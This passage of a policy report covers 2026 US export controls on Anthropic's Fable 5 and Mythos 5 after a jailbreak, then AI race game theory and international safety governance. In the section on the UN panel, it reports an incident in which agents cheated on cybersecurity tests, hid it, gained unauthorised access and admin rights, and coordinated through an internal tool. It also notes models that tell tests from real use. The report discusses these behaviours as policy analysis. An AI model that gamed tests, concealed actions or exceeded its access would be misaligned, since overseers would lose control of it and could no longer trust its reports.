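Lutnick's letter extended this idea to people who merely use a model. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's computers, so she receives much less of the technology than the engineer did. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by lawyers at Mayer Brown, cites three opinions the Commerce Department published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies had relied on these opinions ever since. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and this suggests the department did not already have that power.

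Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes more generally that it is unsettled how a law about cross-border transfers applies to models that stay in the United States while their capabilities are sold worldwide. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal authority.

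The order was also hard to carry out. A provider can block connections from abroad fairly well, but this doesn't exclude foreigners inside the country. An account usually comes with an email address and a payment card, neither of which shows the user's nationality. Nationality is even harder to check for business customers. A firm in Chicago may connect its sales software to Fable 5 through a single account used by 300 employees, some of them foreign, and its agents may send requests at night when nobody is working. The National Law Review (2026) advised companies to look for such hidden connections, including tools that automatically switch to the newest model. Anthropic also had to lock out its own foreign employees.

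With more time, a provider could ask every user for proof of citizenship, much as banks check identity. That would be expensive and would not settle whose nationality counts when an agent does the work.

### Was the flaw serious?

Administration officials and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of nearly everything that led to the order. Most of the officials spoke anonymously, and Anthropic had a valuable product to defend.

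| In dispute | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Foreign military intelligence services might get hold of the models | The jailbreak gave users nothing that other public models did not offer |
| Testing before release | Anthropic did not comply with the voluntary testing regime | The government tested Fable 5 and approved its release |
| The response | Officials asked for technical experts on Friday morning, and they arrived on Sunday night | Technical staff met officials online throughout the weekend |

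One senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the order (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI, was milder, writing that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and that the problem should be easy to solve.

Anthropic first responded with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which called the order a misunderstanding. The company said that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that recalling models for such things would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It later tested other models, and several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit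 a flaw, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could do that too.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others should be able to repeat them fairly easily, and the Commerce Department has published nothing that contradicts the results. If the results are right, the order did very little to hinder attackers, who could have used one of the other models.

Officials could still have been reasonably worried. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with added safeguards, and somebody had found a gap in them within three days of the launch. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that someone will probably find a jailbreak one day that opens up a wide range of these abilities. A cautious official might want to know more before leaving the model online over a weekend. According to Axios, one official wanted it locked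 down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks.

Many security experts thought the order was misguided, because the people who repair systems were using the models too. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, compared the treatment of Fable to "the death penalty" for a speeding offence. On 14 June a group of experts wrote to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking them to lift the restrictions and create a new process for judging the risks of AI. The letter had more than 80 signatures in the first reports, including those of security chiefs at Nvidia and Adobe. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later counted more than 120.

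Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the evidence in a letter of 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked twelve questions, among them whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what exactly would persuade the department to withdraw the order.

A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified before a House committee (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said that assessing models was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests them for the US government. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that the law did not require them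 to review a letter of this kind.

### The reaction of allies

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for a British exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that Washington saw "zero chance" of one, a phrase from a single unnamed source in the Telegraph. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that officials expected to lift the restrictions for all countries together, if at all.

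The refusal makes some sense if the concern was a faulty safeguard, which would be equally faulty in every country, but less if the concern was Chinese and Russian intelligence. American chip rules have often treated close allies better than other countries, and Lutnick could likewise have issued licences for British users.

According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after long negotiations, and the order blocked that access days later. The European Commission responded that security was a shared concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an article in the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika based on Financial Times reporting. At the G7 summit in France that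 week, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase excluded countries' fears of a gap.

Some Europeans could also take the order as a vindication. The Commission had just proposed a law to keep strategically important AI from depending on the goodwill of foreign states, and Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) predicted that the shutdown would strengthen the case for that law. It also compared the order with American controls on encryption in the 1990s, which failed once good encryption software was freely available around the world. A hosted model is easier to withhold than encryption software was, but open-weight models, which are harder to withhold, keep improving.

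### What Anthropic had to do

An official told the Washington Post in June that the administration would lift the order once Anthropic had accounted for everyone with access to Mythos and had made Fable 5 harder to jailbreak. The administration first eased the order on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, remained restricted.

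Under the June 26 letter, access no longer depended on nationality. Foreign employees of a listed organisation could use Mythos 5, and so could Anthropic's foreign staff. But Chatham House notes that the listed organisations were all American. A British engineer at an approved company in Virginia could therefore use the model again, while her former colleagues at a bank in London still could not.

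On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, it is not obvious why the order had to stay in place until new ones were ready.

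Anthropic also agreed to search for security risks and fix them, to tell the government when it finds people using its models maliciously, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its own, more specific list, the company promises to give US agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic hopes this could become the start of a template for global coordination. So far, its published promises are to the American government and give no other country a right to test or use a model.

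Foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 immediately. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring their access, even though it no longer needed a licence. It had earlier planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which also notes that the Commerce Department can revoke access again.

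### Controls on models since July

No second order against a named model has become public, but this is limited evidence that none was issued. The department sends such letters privately to a single company, and the press learned of the June order within hours largely because a popular product disappeared.

The government has also limited the release of models without issuing orders. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first and gave officials the partners' names. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary process. Developers who have seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days will probably comply without an order.

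Unlike the June order, BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips does not restrict the use of models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also deleted the Diffusion Framework's control on the weights of advanced models. Foreign customers therefore have no published standard for judging whether they might lose access to an American model.

Britain had another disappointment in September. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, was one of the outside groups that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch to find weaknesses. But it could not test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it on 1 September, though comparable American organisations could, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.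 The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency received the older Mythos 5 that month.

Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this. Nobody has confirmed it, and Anthropic declined to comment. But that same month OpenAI gave the institute its Astra model before release, which suggests that no general ban was in force.

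### A safety measure, a nationalist one, or both

There is good evidence that safety mattered. A report about a safeguard prompted the order, and the department withdrew the order after Anthropic changed the safeguard. Foreign users then got the same Fable 5 as Americans, whereas a government intent on keeping the best agents at home could have required a weaker version for export. The order also damaged American business, and a techno-nationalist thinking long term would probably not have chosen it. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argues that the order undercut the administration's campaign to sell American AI abroad by giving other countries another reason to build their own.

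But the order sorted users by nationality, whereas a pure safety measure would have sorted them by what they might do with the model. It applied to a British hospital repairing its computers but not to an American criminal. When access to Mythos 5 began to return, American organisations got it first. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick giving two purposes when he announced the end of the controls: to align the US government and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

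The choice of law explains part of this. The administration had first wanted Anthropic to pause the release for everybody, but the executive order gave it no power to require that. Export law did, but it applies only to foreigners and foreign destinations. In an emergency, officials may use whatever legal power is available. That explains the wording of the 12 June order, but not the all-American list two weeks later, when there had been time to add a British or Japanese name.

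The administration also had a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist. Officials might have settled the matter informally with another developer. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how Washington treats American AI companies in general, let alone to what Beijing would do. It also ended too soon to show whether the administration would have kept the controls on a model that was safe but gave the United States a large military advantage.

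On balance, the order looks like a safety measure that officials carried out by nationalist means and then relaxed according to nationalist priorities. Chatham House's objection holds whether safety or nationalism was the stronger motive. The ban also covered foreign safety institutes, so it shut out some of the people best able to judge whether the flaw was serious.

Technical cooperation alone was not enough to keep Britain's access to Fable 5 in June 2026. Britain had worked on the safeguards and the institute had tested the model, but apparently nobody had said this would protect British access, and no known agreement gave British users a claim on the model in return. It is unclear whether Washington would have kept a formal promise.

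## Why states race against a risk they share, and what a promise of access changes

British testers helped to make Fable 5 safer for everyone who used it, including people in countries that had done no testing. A country that pays for safety work often gets only part of the benefit, while others benefit for free. Economists use the idea of a public good to explain why countries then do too little of this work. Game theorists have also modelled why countries in a race might knowingly take risks that threaten them all. In one model, teams take fewer risks when losing the race would harm them less, so a leading country may have a reason to promise its rivals access to its agents.

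### Three ways to supply safety

One person's use of a public good, such as a stable climate, leaves no less for others, and the supplier cannot keep anyone from benefiting. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) considers how far AI safety fits this definition. A lower risk of disaster fits it well, since it protects every country, whether or not that country paid. Many of the means of lowering the risk do not fit, because experts and computing power are scarce, and a government can keep a testing tool secret to protect its technological advantage.

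Every country benefits from safety work whether or not it contributes, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. How much this free-riding matters depends on how the contributions combine. Blomquist and colleagues describe three ways they can combine and suggest safety measures for each, from which the risks are fairly easy to infer.

Reducing some risks depends on countries' combined effort. Rules on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed broad participation from the countries that made and used them. The paper's AI example is developing standards together for assessing safety. Such standards would help with the recurring accidents that hastily tested agents cause, like the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. Each country that tests agents properly makes these accidents a little rarer, but if too few take part, developers can move to places with laxer rules.

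For other risks, everyone's safety depends on the least careful country. A disease outbreak that one government fails to notice can spread to all the others. Unsafe AI development in one country could also endanger everyone, for example if an agent escaped its developer's control and copied itself to computers abroad. If one developer switched off its safeguards, precautions in other countries would give little protection.

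Sometimes the best single attempt is enough. Nobody can yet guarantee that a very capable agent will do what its users intend, but one laboratory might find a method that works for everybody. Blomquist and colleagues mention formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification.

These differences affect who can ask for something in return. A rich country can pay for a breakthrough by itself and needs nothing from the others. A country that might become the weakest link has more leverage, even if it is poor, because the leading countries are safer when it can monitor its own data centres. They might well give it testing tools and trained staff for that purpose, but they would not need to give it their best agents.

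A breakthrough in AI safety might not reach other countries. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety research also makes systems more capable. An agent that reliably follows instructions is safer, but it is also a better worker or weapon, so a government that knows how to build one may prefer not to share the method.

### A model of the race

Free-riding explains why a country would spend too little on safety. In a race, a country may also drop precautions that it could easily afford, because they slow it down.

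*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. When μ is small, the teams differ little in capability, so taking fewer precautions can easily decide the race.

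The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The teams are in identical positions, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. In equilibrium no team can gain by changing its choice alone, so a tiny cut in safety, ε, must do a team as much harm as good.

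The benefit is a better chance of winning, which rises by about ε/μ. Winning is only worth something if the AI works, which has probability s, and the team is then better off by e than if a rival had succeeded. So the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The harm occurs when the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. Disaster is then more likely by ε, so the loss is ε/n.

Setting gain equal to loss gives s = μ/(ne). Safety can't exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever μ is at least ne. The full solution is therefore s = min(1, μ/(ne)), as Armstrong and colleagues give it. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so more teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous.

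### Access as a smaller loss

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss access to the winner's AI. Treating a credible promise of access as a reduction in enmity (e) is an interpretation of their model, though a fairly natural one, because a state that expects to use the winner's agents loses less by coming second. They do recommend lowering enmity, and one way they suggest is "sharing technologies or discoveries".

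Take two states, with μ = 0.5. If each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster, e is 1. Each then chooses a safety level of s = 0.5/(2 × 1) = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Now suppose each promises the other access to its agents if it wins, and both believe the promise. If this lowers e to 0.5, safety rises to 0.5. If it lowers e to 0.25, safety reaches 1 and the risk disappears.

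The promise of access has to be very good to achieve that. At e = 0.25, a state values its rival's success at three-quarters of its own. Hosted access to a weaker export version, which the winner could quickly switch off, would hardly be worth that much. Access also does little to address some of the loser's fears, such as the winner's army.

Safety also depends on the number of teams. With three states instead of two, and e still at 0.25, it falls back to two-thirds. A government that shuts other countries out may therefore make the race more dangerous if some of them respond by starting their own frontier programmes. The model probably exaggerates this effect, because it draws every team's capability from the same range, while most newcomers would start far behind.

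The result also depends heavily on ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues work out two further cases, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for the same two states:

| Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
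| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

When all teams know everyone's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it takes fewer precautions the smaller its lead. Developers today can compare their public models fairly well, so the last column probably describes the present better than the first. In that last column, a good promise halves the risk.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In its model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, whereas Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to each other. A firm that can work in secret for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from breaking an understanding. Armstrong's model is therefore not enough reason to conclude that governments should keep test results secret.

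In the race model, access supports safety, but the model has no mechanism by which safety would produce access. If two states became equally careful for another reason, such as mutual inspection, the leader would have no further reason to share its agents. Sharp and colleagues hope that safety can have this effect, suggesting that a consensus on safety could make governance more equitable.

A promise also reduces the danger only if it goes to a state that could otherwise race, because countries that cannot compete do not count towards n. The model therefore gives the United States a reason to offer its agents to China, but no reason to offer them to Kenya.

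### One winner and equal fear

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins decisively. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a similar assumption about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do all the intellectual work people do. In Tan's model, whoever builds AGI second receives almost nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner could dominate the losers completely.

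No company has yet won in that sense, and capable agents are on sale from both the United States and China. If leads turn out to be temporary, losing does less harm even without a promise of access, so the promise is less necessary. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory.

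In Armstrong's model, all teams also fear disaster equally. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will take more risks than the formula predicts. Even one that takes the danger seriously may accept a great deal of risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Some states might even prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. That would put e above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

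Tan argues that the danger would not stop the race by itself, however large it was. If a state waits while its rival goes ahead, it still suffers any catastrophe that follows. The cost of the catastrophe therefore cancels out of its decision, leaving the advantage of being first. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which states deploy an AI that they expect to do more harm than good.

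Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful. In their model, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady pace, and whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if this risk is low, but if it is high, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can do best by pausing until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

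The disagreement is largely about what a pause achieves. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will continue regardless, so one side's restraint protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that stops reduces the danger, because its rival needs time to catch up and may then have its own reasons to stop. Tan draws a similar contrast with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which looks at the choice before a race begins and finds that cooperation can be stable if the expected loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

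How useful a promise of access would be depends on whether states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits several earlier writers with the argument that the AI race is a trust dilemma. If they are right, states already want restraint and mainly need assurance that others will hold back, which inspections can provide better than access can. A promise of access is more useful in a prisoner's dilemma, where restraint requires making winning less attractive.

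*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into the preference for early gains, the hazard that each developer creates for others, and the contest for the prize. Sharing access would mainly affect the contest, so it addresses only part of the problem.

### A promise that the winner can break

The race model takes the value of losing as given, so it cannot show whether the winner would keep a promise of access. Suppose the United States promises China access to its best agents if China slows down. Once the American lead is large enough, China can no longer threaten to catch up, and the United States can withdraw the offer without serious consequences. China can foresee this, so it has little reason to slow down. This is a commitment problem because both sides might prefer the deal, but the side that has to deliver last cannot bind itself to do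 so.

After the June order, which made no exception even for Britain, a rival would have good reason to expect this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists benefit sharing among the ways to slow a race, but only as soft commitments, on the grounds that hard ones are "likely technically infeasible".

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose a way around this problem in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their model, the state that is behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader keeps sharing other discoveries with it. The shared knowledge keeps the weaker state close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats. Money doesn't provide this protection, because a leader that pays its rival to stay out will eventually be so far ahead that it can stop paying. A rival that sees this coming will refuse the money.

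When the rewards for being first are high, such a deal is possible only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. A state close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead has little to fear. The deal doesn't require perfect monitoring by either side, but the leader must keep its rival capable of racing, which a techno-nationalist wants to prevent.

A leader can also make its promise of access credible by handing over something it cannot take back, such as the weights of a good model. It then gives up the control it would have kept by hosting the model itself. An agent that was excellent midway through the race may also be of little use against the winner's agent.

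Tan suggests making the prize smaller in advance, for instance through windfall clauses, which require a winner to share part of its gains. In Tan's model, either a large enough share or a large enough legal liability for the developer removes the pressure to deploy an AI that is expected to do more harm than good. Both measures seem more practical for companies than for states. An American court could hold OpenAI to a windfall clause, at least while the company remains weaker than the government, but no court could enforce one against the United States if it won the race.

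The last reply is that the race may never have a final winner. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can restrain firms now, and a leader that still needs something from others has a similar reason to keep its promises. China already uses its hold on rare earths as this kind of leverage. But this works only while the other side has something to withhold. Most countries that want access to agents have no rare earths and no frontier developers, so an irrevocable transfer is probably more reliable for them than any threat.

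### What rivals can safely do together

Rivals can cooperate on safety without a grand bargain of this kind. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that rivals have often worked together when it suited them. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons, and an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans too. Chinese and American scientists already write many papers on AI safety together. Since 2017, American safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country.

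The paper weighs four risks of such cooperation:

- Safety research may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It may help a rival more than it helps the country in the lead.
- It may reveal other secrets. To estimate how much damage an AI attack could do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weaknesses.
- A partner may abuse the cooperation, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

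Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of work and consider verification and shared protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than evaluations and infrastructure.

Verification means checking a claim that somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. An evaluation tries to discover what a model can do, and both the findings and the methods may be useful to a rival. Testers who want to know how dangerous a model could be look for ways to get the best performance out of it. One such method, telling the model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. A joint method for confirming the size of a training run reveals much less to a rival.

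Protocols are written procedures that set out, for example, what counts as an AI incident and who should be told. They mostly record what all parties already know, so there is little to steal. An agreed protocol might have shortened the twelve weeks between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email. Countries can still try to write standards that favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues give Chinese examples from telecommunications but consider them exceptions.

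Infrastructure includes software for running tests and, more ambitiously, a shared computing centre for safety research. Of the areas for cooperation, it has the clearest connection to access, and the paper notes that it could help spread the benefits of AI more widely. It is also risky, because chips that run safety experiments can train a weapon just as well. Rivals can therefore cooperate most easily in the areas that do least to give other countries usable agents. Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks, so their ranking does not show that the easier areas are more valuable.

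### Obstacles to verification

Verification is easier than the alternatives, but still hard. Bucknall and colleagues note that inspectors who count chips in a data centre may also learn how its owner protects it. Engineers may need to know a chip's secrets to design a device that reports on its activity. A partner in the design might insert a backdoor that lets it fake compliance later, although publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this riskier for the partner. The methods are also immature, and formal verification does not yet work for language models, let alone for agents that interact with people.

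Even good inspections may fail when they matter most. According to Tan, verification slows a race during development but creates instability near the end, when one side might be able to break out and finish. Tan proposes combining verification with a shared prize, so that a side gains less by breaking out. This brings back the commitment problem, because the winner has to share the prize after winning.

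The political obstacles may be larger. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) describes international coordination as "close to impossible" under present conditions. It argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry because it can regulate the industry at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. It concludes that neither government can currently agree to enforceable terms.

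The argument about the United States seems too strong. American law can restrain American developers, but it does little to prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory, and Washington can hardly ask Beijing for limits while refusing any itself. In September 2026 several heads of American AI companies backed a slower pace, and Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. But neither group can sign a treaty, and a government may decide that keeping its lead is worth the risk of a rival's accidents.

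The Chinese objection is more precise and narrower. It rules out inspections that open up the model itself, but it does not obviously rule out checks on the number of chips in a data centre or the computing power used in training. Such checks could support a limit on the size of new models. They would reveal little about whether an existing agent is safe, and they would not help a foreign government that wants to know what it is buying.

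A promise of access is in some ways easier to check than a promise of restraint. A ministry in Jakarta knows within minutes if an American provider has cut it off. But checking whether its agent is as capable as the one customers in California use would be much harder, because the provider can weaken a hosted model without announcing it. The ministry would need to test both versions regularly, and would need the provider's permission to do so.

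Chatham House thinks a durable system may come only after a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination. Tan doubts that even a crisis would be enough, because a disaster short of ruin leaves the prize for winning as large as before. The intrusions at Hugging Face and Medicare were too small to settle the question. If Tan is right, governments will keep racing even after a much worse accident frightens them, unless something also makes coming second less harmful.

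## What governments agree on about AI safety, and what the network of safety institutes does

Governments can agree about AI safety at three levels. The first is facts, such as whether an agent can break into a government website by itself. The second is testing methods, so that examiners in two countries get the same result when they test the same agent. The third is binding duties, such as warning another country when an agent has got into its systems. Australia and OpenAI largely agreed on the facts of the Medicare break-in once both knew about it. But no rule had required OpenAI to report it, and the company's email arrived twelve weeks after the break-in.

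International bodies have made a good deal of progress toward agreeing on the facts about AI safety, and some toward agreeing on methods. They have created very few duties, and none of their agreements gives a country the right to use another country's AI agents.

### Two scientific panels

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the first AI summit in 2023, is the most widely supported account of the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads it. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, and about 30 countries and international organisations, including China, supported it. The United States supported the first edition but declined to support the second.

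The report covers misuse of AI, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses. It warns that some models can now tell a test from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that they will behave well afterwards. Bengio and his colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose measures that turn out to be useless, while those that wait for better evidence may act too late. The report summarises research without recommending policies, so a government can accept all of its findings without committing to act on them.

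The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American and Chinese scientists serve on the panel as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

In September 2026, the panel published its first brief, on the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to Global Issues, Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said researchers had long warned that people might lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the skill to pursue that goal, and an environment that did not prevent it. He said all three conditions had now occurred together outside the laboratory.

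The details in the brief roughly fit that claim. The agents tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests and hid their attempts. They were skilled enough to gain unauthorised internet access and administrator rights. They also found an internal software tool that let agents in separate test runs exchange messages, although it wasn't designed for that. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group.

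The panel also criticised the neglect of basic cybersecurity, which gives some support to the view that carelessness was mainly to blame for the incident. But it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If that is right, better security would remove only one of the three conditions.

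Most governments have little influence over an AI agent's goals and capabilities, which the developer shapes in training. They control only part of the agent's environment, mainly the computers on their own territory.

Support for these findings is somewhat narrower than it looks, because Bengio helps to lead both projects and the US government backed neither the second report nor the panel. But the Trump administration seems to object to international bodies more than to their findings. It does not deny that the most capable models can be dangerous, and in June it restricted two of them because it feared how foreign intelligence services might use them.

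### Four summit declarations

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023. None of the declarations is legally binding.

| Summit | Who signed | Main subject | What it obliged anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | The risk of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI | Nothing; signatories said they would cooperate on research and meet again |
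| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries, including the US but not China, and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Nothing for governments; 16 companies made voluntary promises |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the US or the UK | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Nothing |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, China and the UK | Spreading the benefits of AI, with a voluntary charter on wider access | Nothing |

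The promises companies made at Seoul come closest to a duty. Companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company sets its own level, and nobody can penalise a company that changes its mind.

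At the Paris summit, attention moved away from safety. Fuelle and Lang (2025), in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, recall that President Macron called it "a time for innovation and acceleration", while Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, apparently for different reasons. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and gave too little attention to national security.

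The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the subject changed from catastrophic harm to sharing benefits. Part of the increase is because Bletchley was a small, invitation-only meeting. It is also easier to sign a text in favour of wider access when it commits nobody to provide any. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Four months later it cut off every foreign user of Fable 5, including those in India, who had no grounds for complaint under the charter.

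Governments used the summits to start work that lasted. The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report* and the first safety institutes, and the Seoul summit led to the network that now connects the institutes.

### Talks at the United Nations and between the two leading countries

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Every UN member has the right to take part, including countries that build no frontier models. The agenda includes both safety and the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries, two issues that most other forums treat separately. The Dialogue's chairs publish a summary of what governments said, but governments don't negotiate commitments there.

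The talks between the United States and China involve far fewer people and could matter more. The two countries announced them on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same. Both texts set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text uses AI. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

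The White House wrote of the "next" exchange because the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue. It took place during trade talks in the United States that month, China's commerce ministry said, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the dialogue. They also lead the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could easily interrupt the work on safety.

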